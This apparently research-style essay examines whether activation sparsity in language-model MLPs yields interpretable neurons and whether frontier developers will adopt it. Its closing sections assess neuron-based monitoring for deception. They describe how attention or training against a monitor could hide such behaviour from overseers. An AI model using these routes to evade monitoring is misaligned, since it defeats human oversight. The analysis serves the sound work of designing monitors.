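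To study neurons' causal roles, Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, small groups of neurons that together produce a particular behaviour. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to the circuit step by step, setting all neurons outside it to zero. Eleven neurons were enough to recover 95% of the probability. Zeroing just those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth, while zeroing 11 random neurons hardly changed it.

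Some neurons in the circuit respond to words such as "for" and "something", others respond to hunger or to a named character, and later neurons make "eat" more likely. When Korznikov and colleagues multiplied the hunger neuron's activation by −5, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. Across all 16, the median circuit had 12 neurons, though for one prompt even 50 neurons didn't reach 95%. But a circuit that can produce a prediction isn't always necessary for it. For a sentence that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough, yet the model kept 90% of the probability without them. Other neurons evidently support the same prediction, so someone who read only the circuit would miss part of the explanation.

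### What the readable neurons cost

Sparsity increases the loss, and adding neurons reduces it. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the 35 models, where M is the number of neurons divided by 256, the length of the token's vector, and K is the number of active neurons:

```
loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)
```

According to the formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide compensates for this. The paper describes combining a small K with a wider MLP as a possible route to large interpretable models, since MoE models already have very wide MLPs.

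The fit is good overall (R² = 0.944), but the differences it describes are small. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss is 1.466. This error is about half the predicted effect of cutting K from 64 to 8, so the figure of 2.3 is uncertain.

Sparsity makes the MLP easier to interpret, but the sparse MLP needs about four times as many multiplications as a dense one with the same loss. It has 8,192 neurons, eight times as many as the dense MLP, and has to compute all their activations before it can select eight. This takes 2.1 million multiplications per token, while the entire dense MLP takes only 0.5 million. The sparse MLP would need fewer multiplications than the dense one only if a predictor could select the neurons with less than about an eighth of the work of running the full 8,192-neuron MLP.

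Dead neurons also limit how far the MLP can be widened. The training program reset neurons that were almost never active, but 3.5% of neurons in the main model were still dead. With 16,384 neurons and K still at 8, the share rose to 22.9%. A larger model might avoid this, since more varied text would give rarely active neurons more chances to be useful.

The stories are a further limit because their vocabulary and plots are simple, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to give most useful patterns their own neuron. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The objection by Bricken and colleagues applies more strongly to a model trained on the whole web, which has many more concepts to represent.

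### How compression mixes the neurons again

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether compressing a sparse MLP would produce polysemantic neurons. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of the third layer's sparse MLP, which has 8,192 neurons. The dense MLP was fairly accurate, with an error of 7.8% relative to the size of the output.

For each sparse neuron, they measured which dense neurons were active at the same time. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a typical dense neuron. The two figures are consistent because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, and 20 × 8 = 160, which is close to 150.

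One dense neuron mixed four unrelated patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled averages of the weights of the sparse neurons they combined (cosine similarity 0.60, versus 0.15 for a shuffled version).

This supports the idea that polysemantic neurons are a compressed form of a larger, more specialised set. The two MLPs compute nearly the same function, but the neurons of one are much easier for a person to interpret. Developers who want cheap models generally want fewer weights, which favours the compressed form.

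### Small circuits in an ordinary Llama model

Compact circuits appear in ordinary models as well as in models trained to be sparse, so they are not good evidence that such training makes neurons interpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs.

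The test uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The first should continue with "have" and the second with "has". Arora and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the difference between the two verbs, kept those with the highest scores, and replaced the activation of each other neuron with its average. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

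They compared the neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network, trained after the model, that rewrites a layer's values as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because they expect these items, called features, to be easier to interpret than neurons. In this test, circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of SAE features.

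Earlier studies reached a different conclusion for two reasons. First, they looked at the MLP's output, in which each entry mixes contributions from every neuron. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the activations that enter the down projection. Second, they used a less accurate method to estimate each neuron's effect. The new method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it traces an effect backwards, and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

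In Llama 3.1 8B, 200 of about 459,000 neurons is 0.04%. In the TinyStories model, 12 of 40,960 is 0.03%. The tests aren't equivalent, because one covers many sentences and keeps neurons outside the circuit at their averages, while the other covers a single prediction and sets those neurons to zero. Even so, a small circuit alone is weak evidence that sparse training has made neurons monosemantic.

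The Llama result also concerns only one contrast. The neurons outside the circuit still contribute their average values, which may be enough for much of the rest of the prediction. More importantly, the test shows that few neurons matter for this task, but it does not rule out that they have other roles. A neuron that helps choose between "has" and "have" may do something unrelated in a legal document or a computer program.

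Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, which they compared with descriptions written by a language model in earlier work. They selected 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, the model named the capital of another state when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons.

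In a larger set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Some individual neurons in a dense model can therefore have a clear and consistent role.

Most of the 257 neurons weren't among the 23, however, and some of the 23 had broader meanings than their group's name suggests. One in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and a reader who knew only that description would not guess that it helps produce "Austin" here. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

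SAE features are also an imperfect standard. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the sparse TinyStories model, where the right answer is known because each MLP output is the sum of eight neurons' contributions. They gave the SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest SAE feature was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. So matching SAE features in circuit size doesn't mean a set of neurons gives the best possible explanation.

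### From 0.1% to half of the neurons

The main sparsity methods differ widely in how many neurons they leave active:

| Model | Active neurons per MLP | Active share | When it becomes sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 8 of 8,192 | 0.1% | From the start |
| L1-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model | 29 of 5,632 | 0.5% | From the start |
| Gemma 3n E4B, first ten layers | about 819 of 16,384 | 5% | During training |
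| Spark Transformer | 1,106 of 13,824 | 8% | From the start |
| ProSparse-7B | about 1,180 of 11,008 | 11% | In further training |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a 50% cutoff | about 7,170 of 14,336 | 50% | After training |

Only the L1-trained model comes close to the sparsity of the TinyStories model. With 29 active neurons, the L1-trained model has little room to cancel unwanted contributions, so the specialisation argument should apply fairly well. However, the study of this model measured only how many neurons are active for each token, not what each neuron responds to. In Spark Transformer, more than a thousand neurons are active for each token and can easily work in combination. Thresholding leaves several thousand active.

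*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence at an intermediate active share, though not for MLP neurons. The researchers applied top-k to the vector that each layer passes to the next, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries (6% or 3%). The last two of up to 24 layers stayed dense. They used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over the vocabulary. Entropy was between 6 and 7 in nearly all the sparse models' layers with top-k, while in the dense models it started above 9 and was higher in most layers.

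In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an entropy of 9.4 is equivalent to responding equally to about 12,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. The entries had become much more selective, but 670 tokens can still cover many concepts. Some of the drop in entropy is automatic, since an entry that is usually zero responds to fewer tokens.

This selectivity came with a large drop in performance. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on an easy science test fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, not far above guessing. These figures contradict Takahashi and colleagues' claim that top-k doesn't materially degrade performance. Spark Transformer shows that MLP neurons tolerate masking better.

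Researchers could start with the 35 TinyStories models released by Korznikov and colleagues to study how interpretability changes with the active share. The models' active shares range from 0.05% to 25%, but only the main sparse model has published scores. A model with 64 of 1,024 neurons active has a share of 6%, close to Spark Transformer's. A score near 0.6 for this model would suggest that the sparsity useful for speed is too mild to make neurons readable, while a score near 0.85 would make a much stronger case that sparsity chosen for speed also makes neurons readable.

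For larger models, ProSparse-7B allows a more direct comparison because it started as Llama 2 7B. A researcher could take the same few hundred neurons in both models, describe each from its most activating texts, and test the descriptions on new texts. Also testing the original Llama 2 7B weights with a mask that keeps 11% of the neurons would separate the effect of masking from that of retraining. The TinyStories scores, based on 100 neurons, had an uncertainty of about ±0.05, which using around 400 neurons would roughly halve.

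Gemma 3n would be harder to test because only its first ten layers use the mask. Early and late layers differ in any model, so a comparison within Gemma 3n couldn't separate the effects of sparsity from those of depth. The early layers of a dense Gemma model would be a better baseline, though other differences in architecture would remain.

### Whether experts in MoE models are monosemantic

The specialisation argument could apply to whole experts in an MoE model or to the neurons inside them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that small MoE networks trained on artificial data were more monosemantic than dense ones with similar loss, but left open whether this holds for large language models.

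*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 12 language models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier used to detect a concept, such as a part of speech or a type of computer code, from a small number of neurons. If a probe works with just one neuron, that neuron probably tracks the concept. Across 58 concepts, single-neuron probes worked much better in MoE models than in dense ones. The advantage was larger in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. The probes also worked better in OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, than in a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

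However, the method favours MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and any expert. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, which gave them 6,144 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only one MLP per layer. Models with sparser routing also tend to have more experts, which could explain part of the trend. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already removed many texts that might have wrongly activated its neurons. The results show that MoE models contain good detectors for many concepts, but not that a typical neuron in an expert has only one meaning.

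Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts. Many descriptions referred to narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8 on a test in which half the texts activated the expert. F1 combines the share of the expert's texts that a description identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. Answering "active" for every text would score 0.67.

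Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached the opposite conclusion about experts. For each expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then grouped the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one subject, its features should fall into a single cluster. Unrelated features would occupy about 16.6 clusters by chance. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, both far above one, though the exact numbers depend on how finely the method divides the clusters. An expert's features therefore have something in common but cover many subjects. For example, one expert responded to both instructions in C programs and the names of spices.

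Lasy and colleagues also tested descriptions produced by the earlier method on a stricter test, where only 15% of the texts activated the expert. Always answering "active" would score 0.26 on this test. The earlier method's descriptions scored 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, while descriptions that listed an expert's separate subjects scored 0.60 and 0.49, respectively. An accurate description of an expert therefore seems to need several unrelated parts.

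The two studies can both be right, because an expert that handles spices and C programs might use different neurons for each. Lasy and colleagues accept this possibility, but their explanation for mixed experts also gives a reason to doubt it. Spices and C programs rarely occur together, so the same expert can process both with little interference. A single neuron could respond to both for the same reason. Testing descriptions of randomly chosen expert neurons on ordinary text, including text the router sends to other experts, would help settle the question.

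Combinations of experts may be easier to interpret than single ones. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded the highest-ranked expert for each token in nine successive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same sequence of experts, or path, often had related meanings, even in different languages. The English word "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea. In Qwen3-30B, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

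Tokens that go to the same expert in all nine layers form a narrow group by construction, so the group should be somewhat coherent. When Ye and colleagues formed similar groups from the part of the token's vector that the router does not use, at least 95% were also interpretable, although most contained only repeats of one token. Groups based on the part that the router uses averaged 4.3 different tokens out of ten, which suggests that they reflect meaning and not just spelling. But that meaning belongs to the combination of experts rather than to any single expert, and 32 experts in each of nine layers allow about 35 trillion combinations.

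## Will frontier developers adopt activation sparsity

The hope that cheaper inference will make frontier models readable, without anyone paying for interpretability, depends on four premises:

1. Activation sparsity saves money when a company serves a model to many users.
2. Developers therefore train their models to be sparse.
3. The sparsity that saves money is high enough to make neurons specialise.
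4. Neurons that people can read improve oversight of the model.

The best evidence for specialisation comes from a small story model with 0.1% of its neurons active, a far smaller share than in most models made sparse for speed. The other premises depend on what developers gain from sparsity and what overseers could do with it.

Sparsity clearly saves time when a model serves a single user and its weights sit in slow memory. The case is weaker on shared servers. Skipping neurons in vLLM made a whole model at most about 1.2 times as fast, and the gain disappeared at 512 simultaneous requests on one type of GPU. A speedup of 1.2 frees 17% of the GPU time, which a large provider would value. But developers can save that time in other ways, and their published designs show which ones they prefer.

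### Gemma 4 has no top-k mask

Phones suit activation sparsity because they serve one user and have little memory bandwidth. Google masked 95% of the neurons in the first ten layers of Gemma 3n, its 2025 model for phones. Google DeepMind says the E2B and E4B versions of Gemma 4 are also designed for phones and laptops, so they show whether Google kept the method.

Google did not use activation sparsity in Gemma 4 E2B or E4B. Its configuration file for E4B specifies an ordinary gated MLP with GELU and has no sparsity setting. The evidence for E2B comes from software that runs the model. The llama.cpp program uses the same code for both models, and that code computes every neuron. Hugging Face (2026) bases Gemma 4's text MLP on the one in Gemma 3, although it reuses several other components of Gemma 3n. If Google had trained the models with a sparsity mask, both programs would have to apply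 it to produce the correct output.

The Gemma documentation gives the dimensions of the older model:

| | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 35 | 42 |
| Entries in a token's vector | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Neurons per MLP | 16,384 | 10,240 |
| Neurons in all MLPs | 573,000 | 430,000 |
| Neurons used per token | about 418,000 | 430,000 |
| MLP weights | 3.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| MLP weights read per token, with the gate in full | 2.9 billion | 3.3 billion |

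Gemma 4 E4B has fewer neurons but uses slightly more of them for each token. If Google had masked its first ten layers in the same way, a gate-first program could have skipped about 15% of the MLP weights.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention activation sparsity. Hugging Face's *Welcome Gemma 4* says the new design "leaves out complex or inconclusive features such as Altup", another Gemma 3n feature, which widens the token's vector without a proportional increase in each layer's computation. The remark comes from Hugging Face and doesn't mention activation sparsity, so Google's reason for dropping it remains unknown.

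The technical report does describe how Google made the small models efficient. The largest reduction in memory comes from storing weights at low precision. Google continued training the models with rounded weights so that they would tolerate the rounding. The phone format stores weights in a mixture of 2 and 4 bits, which shrinks E4B from 9.0 GB to 2.3 GB and E2B from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB.

Gemma 4 also keeps Gemma 3n's per-layer embeddings. Each layer has a table with a short vector for every token in the vocabulary, and looks up the current token's vector. In E4B these tables hold 2.8 billion parameters, but each token uses only 10,752 of them, one 256-entry vector from each of 42 layers. This is far sparser than any MLP, and it needs no predictor because the token determines which entries to load.

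The models also come with a drafter for speculative decoding. In E2B and E4B, the drafter uses top-k to pick promising clusters of tokens, so it scores 4,096 possible next tokens instead of all 262,000. Picking the wrong clusters only slows decoding because the main model checks every draft, whereas no similar check catches errors from a top-k mask on the main model's neurons.

### What large open-weight models use instead

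*Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists leading open-weight models from a public ranking in June 2026, in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Apart from Google's own dense models, they are all mixtures of experts:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% |
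| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 100% |

Frontier developers have adopted sparsity, but at the level of whole experts, in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A router selects the experts before their computation starts, and each expert is a dense block of weights that a GPU can load and multiply efficiently. MoE models therefore avoid the two main difficulties of skipping individual neurons, which are finding the active ones in time and gathering their scattered weights.

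Gemma 4 gives a rough idea of how much this reduces quality. Its 26-billion-parameter MoE model uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, about an eighth as many as the dense 31-billion-parameter model. It scores 1438 in the ranking, against 1451 for the dense model, and 82.6% against 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gap is much larger on competitive programming (a rating of 1718 against 2150) and on a test of finding details in long texts (44.1% against 66.4%). So MoE models can also score nearly as well on average while falling further behind on hard tasks. The two models also differ in total size, so the routing may not explain the whole gap.

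DeepSeek V3.2 adds sparse attention, which reduces a cost that sparse MLPs leave untouched.

Google's MaxText code, which supports larger Gemma 4 models, also uses standard MLPs and experts without a top-k mask on neurons.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google haven't published the MLP designs of their strongest models. In the same ranking, the entry for Claude Fable 5, the top closed model, gives neither its architecture type nor its parameter count. A closed developer could already be using activation sparsity, and the open models are only indirect evidence that it isn't.

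### DSpark speeds up generation without changing the outputs

Speculative decoding is probably the strongest rival to activation sparsity, because it doesn't reduce quality. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that DeepSeek uses for its V4 models.

The method preserves quality through its rule for accepting drafted tokens. If the drafter gave a token probability q and the main model gives it probability p, the main model accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). Suppose there are two possible tokens:

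| Token | Drafter's probability | Main model's probability | Chance of acceptance if drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

The drafter proposes A half the time, and the main model accepts 60% of those drafts, so A appears with probability 0.3. B appears with probability 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from drafts of B and 0.2 from rejected drafts of A, which the program replaces with B. These probabilities are exactly those of the main model, so a poor drafter slows generation without making the answers worse.

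Cheng and colleagues write the time per token as

```
time per token = (drafting time + checking time) / tokens produced per round
```

DSpark improves all three quantities. It drafts several tokens in one parallel pass, which saves time but can produce combinations that don't fit together. If "of course" and "no problem" are both likely, separate predictions for each position might give "of problem". A small component called the Markov head prevents many of these errors by adjusting each prediction based on the token just before it.

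Another component estimates the chance that the main model will accept each drafted token, given that it accepted the earlier ones. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the main model accepts every token up to a given position. With estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, those chances are 0.90, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.17, so checking the fourth token adds only 0.17 tokens to the expected output. That is worthwhile on a lightly loaded server but often not on a busy one. DSpark's scheduler compares the expected gain with measurements of the server's speed to decide how many tokens to check for each request.

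In DeepSeek's test with live users, DSpark made generation 60% to 85% faster for each user of V4-Flash and 57% to 78% faster for each user of V4-Pro. The comparison was with DeepSeek's previous drafting method at the same total server output, so these speedups aren't directly comparable with a 17% saving in GPU time. The previous method already used speculative decoding, so the gain over plain generation would be larger.

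*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) tested DSpark with a 285-billion-parameter model. On six maths and programming tests, DSpark produced 2.67 to 3.77 times as many tokens per second as plain generation, compared with 1.80 to 1.93 times for an older drafter. Ordinary conversation would probably gain less, because it is harder to draft than code.

DSpark is also easy to adopt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training the drafter after pretraining, with the main model's weights frozen. During later training, the drafter keeps learning from the changing model but never affects it. If the drafter had turned out badly, DeepSeek could have discarded it and kept the model. By contrast, a developer who builds top-k masking into pretraining has to commit to it before the most expensive part of the project, and finds out only afterwards how well the full-sized model reasons over long answers.

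### Which methods combine with activation sparsity

Sparse attention does more to help activation sparsity than to compete with it. If attention reads fewer tokens at long contexts, the MLPs take up a larger share of the time, so skipping neurons saves a larger fraction of the total time.

Developers can also combine low precision with sparsity, as in the converted Mixtral model that ran on a phone at 4 bits per weight. But low precision leaves less memory traffic for sparsity to save. After a developer cuts the weights from 16 bits to 4, skipping half of them saves an eighth of the original traffic instead of half. Each neuron's block of weights also shrinks to a quarter of its size, which makes scattered reads less efficient.

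Activation sparsity could still skip neurons inside each expert of an MoE model, but routing has already removed most of the MLP computation. The developer would be adding a second kind of sparsity, which runs less efficiently on hardware, to save part of what remains.

Speculative decoding competes most directly with activation sparsity, since both exploit the fact that a GPU spends much of its decoding time waiting for weights. The drafter in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposes five tokens, so the main model may process six positions at once. If each position independently used 5% of the neurons, the six together would need 26%, but at 50% each they would need 98%, leaving almost nothing to skip. Neighbouring tokens share neurons, so the two methods can still work together when activations are very sparse. A developer would do better to choose speculative decoding over the mild sparsity that thresholding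 provides.

### When the saving would justify the loss in quality

A developer can compare the compute that sparsity saves in serving with the extra training needed to recover the lost quality. Suppose, for illustration, that reducing a model's loss by 1% takes 20% more training compute and sparsity makes serving 1.2 times as fast.

| Increase in loss from sparsity | Extra training compute to recover it | Serving compute at which sparsity breaks even |
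|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1.2 times the training compute |
| 2% | 44% | 2.6 times |
| 4% | 107% | 6.4 times |

Lomeli and colleagues' results roughly match the first row for dense models and the last row for an MoE model. A popular model could easily pass the first row's break-even point, but it would need much heavier use to pass the last row's. Mixture of Neuron Experts did better than that MoE model, but only at a small scale, and it is unclear which result would hold for frontier models.

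There are good reasons to think the balance could improve. Larger models have usually tolerated more sparsity. The kernels from Sakana AI and Nvidia also speed up training, which frontier developers spend heavily on, so sparsity could save them money even before they deploy a model.

Activation sparsity could also help with reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a great many practice answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports using DSpark to speed this up. A model trained with a mask from the start could also generate the answers faster. Adding a mask only while generating practice answers would be riskier, because they would come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

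The main obstacle is that chips from Nvidia and other makers work best on dense blocks. *TeleChat to Xing4* notes that DSpark's parallel drafting suits the Ascend 910C, a Chinese chip whose strength is also matrix multiplication. Developers buy the chips that run their current models best, and chip designers optimise for those models, so one good kernel doesn't remove the disadvantage of using scattered neurons.

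Loss of quality is the other obstacle. Sparsity does the most damage to long chains of reasoning, which frontier developers sell as their models' main strength. They would have to retest a sparse model after each stage of training, while an exact method like speculative decoding needs no such tests. A developer with a limited number of engineers will probably try the exact methods first and turn to activation sparsity only when those stop giving large gains.

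### What an overseer would gain

If a developer trained a frontier model with sparse, readable neurons, an overseer could record which neurons were active during a task and search the record for signs of behavior such as deception or attempts to avoid monitoring. Sparsity would make a complete record much smaller.

Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers with 21,504 neurons each, according to Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, or about 1.29 million neurons in total. The table assumes two bytes for each activation and, in the sparse versions, two more for the neuron's number within its layer:

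| Active share | Neurons to record per token | Record per token | Record for a 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,290,000 | 2.6 MB | 26 GB |
| 5% | 64,500 | 258 kB | 2.6 GB |
| 0.5% | 6,450 | 26 kB | 0.26 GB |

A complete record would be useful after an incident, when investigators may not know which neurons matter. The advantage is smaller for routine monitoring, because an overseer who already has a list of 1,000 suspicious neurons can store their activations in 2 kB per token in a dense model too.

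Someone also has to find out what each neuron means, and sparsity doesn't reduce that work. In the TinyStories experiments, the sparse MLP needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense one's loss. A model with a trillion MLP weights and token vectors of 7,000 entries would have about 48 million neurons, so other language models would have to write nearly all the neuron descriptions.

Those descriptions would also have to be more accurate than the best ones so far. The sparse TinyStories model scored 0.87 on a test in which half the texts activated the neuron, but the behaviour an overseer looks for is usually rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 involves deception, and a neuron is active on 87% of those texts and 13% of the rest. Among 100,000 texts, the neuron would flag 87 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 13,000 others, so only about one flagged text in 150 would involve deception.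 An overseer could raise the cutoff, but would then miss more deceptive texts, or combine several neurons, but the signal would then be harder to interpret.

A list of active MLP neurons also doesn't show which earlier tokens influenced the current one through attention. Suppose a neuron for "this is a test" is active when the model reads the instructions. Attention can copy that information to a token thousands of positions later, where it can change the model's decision even if the neuron isn't active again. An overseer who looked only at the neurons active at the later token would miss the reason for the decision.

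Information is hard to see in the residual stream, the token's vector as it passes from layer to layer, for a similar reason. Even if only a few neurons contribute in each layer, the stream is a dense vector that mixes their contributions with those of attention. A later layer can read a combination that no single neuron represents. Sparse neurons would make it easier to see what each MLP adds, but tracing how the model uses it would still require other tools.

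Overseers can already use some of those tools on dense models, including probes, sparse autoencoders and the method that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits. The benefit of sparse neurons is what they add to these methods. This could be substantial, because a neuron is part of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates that computation and can miss parts of it. But nobody can estimate the benefit well until someone compares the two approaches on a realistic monitoring task.

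If a developer used a monitor's output to train the model not to activate suspicious neurons, the training might remove the bad behaviour, or it might move the same computation into attention or into combinations of harmless-looking neurons. Keeping the monitor out of training would reduce this risk.

### Where developers would stop

Developers who care only about speed will increase sparsity until the next step costs more quality than the time it saves. The table shows how many MLP weights a gate-first program reads at different active shares, if tokens choose their neurons independently. The middle column applies to an expert that receives four tokens from a large batch:

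| Active share | One token | Four tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| 8% | 39% | 52% | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 34% | 35% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

On a phone, which processes one token at a time, cutting the share of active neurons to 8% achieves most of the possible saving. Cutting it further to 0.5% reduces the share of MLP weights read only from 39% to 34%, because the program still has to read the whole gate matrix. A developer of phone models would therefore have little reason to approach the sparsity at which researchers have found interpretable neurons.

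By contrast, a dense model on a busy server benefits from sparsity only if it is extreme. With 64 tokens in a batch, an active share of 8% saves almost nothing, while 0.5% saves about half. The interests of developers and overseers would match best in this case, but most large open-weight models no longer have dense MLPs.

MoE models fall in between. Reducing the active share inside experts from 8% to 0.5% would cut the expert weights read from 52% to 35%. If the experts took 45% of the time before any neurons were skipped, as in Qwen3.5-35B on an H200, and their time fell in proportion to the weights read, the whole model would become about 11% faster. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the L1 penalty, reaching 0.5% raised the loss by 1.9%. Under the earlier assumption about training costs, reversing that increase would take about 40% more training compute. A developer might accept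 this for a very heavily used model, but for most others, going down to 0.5% to get readable neurons would need a justification other than speed.
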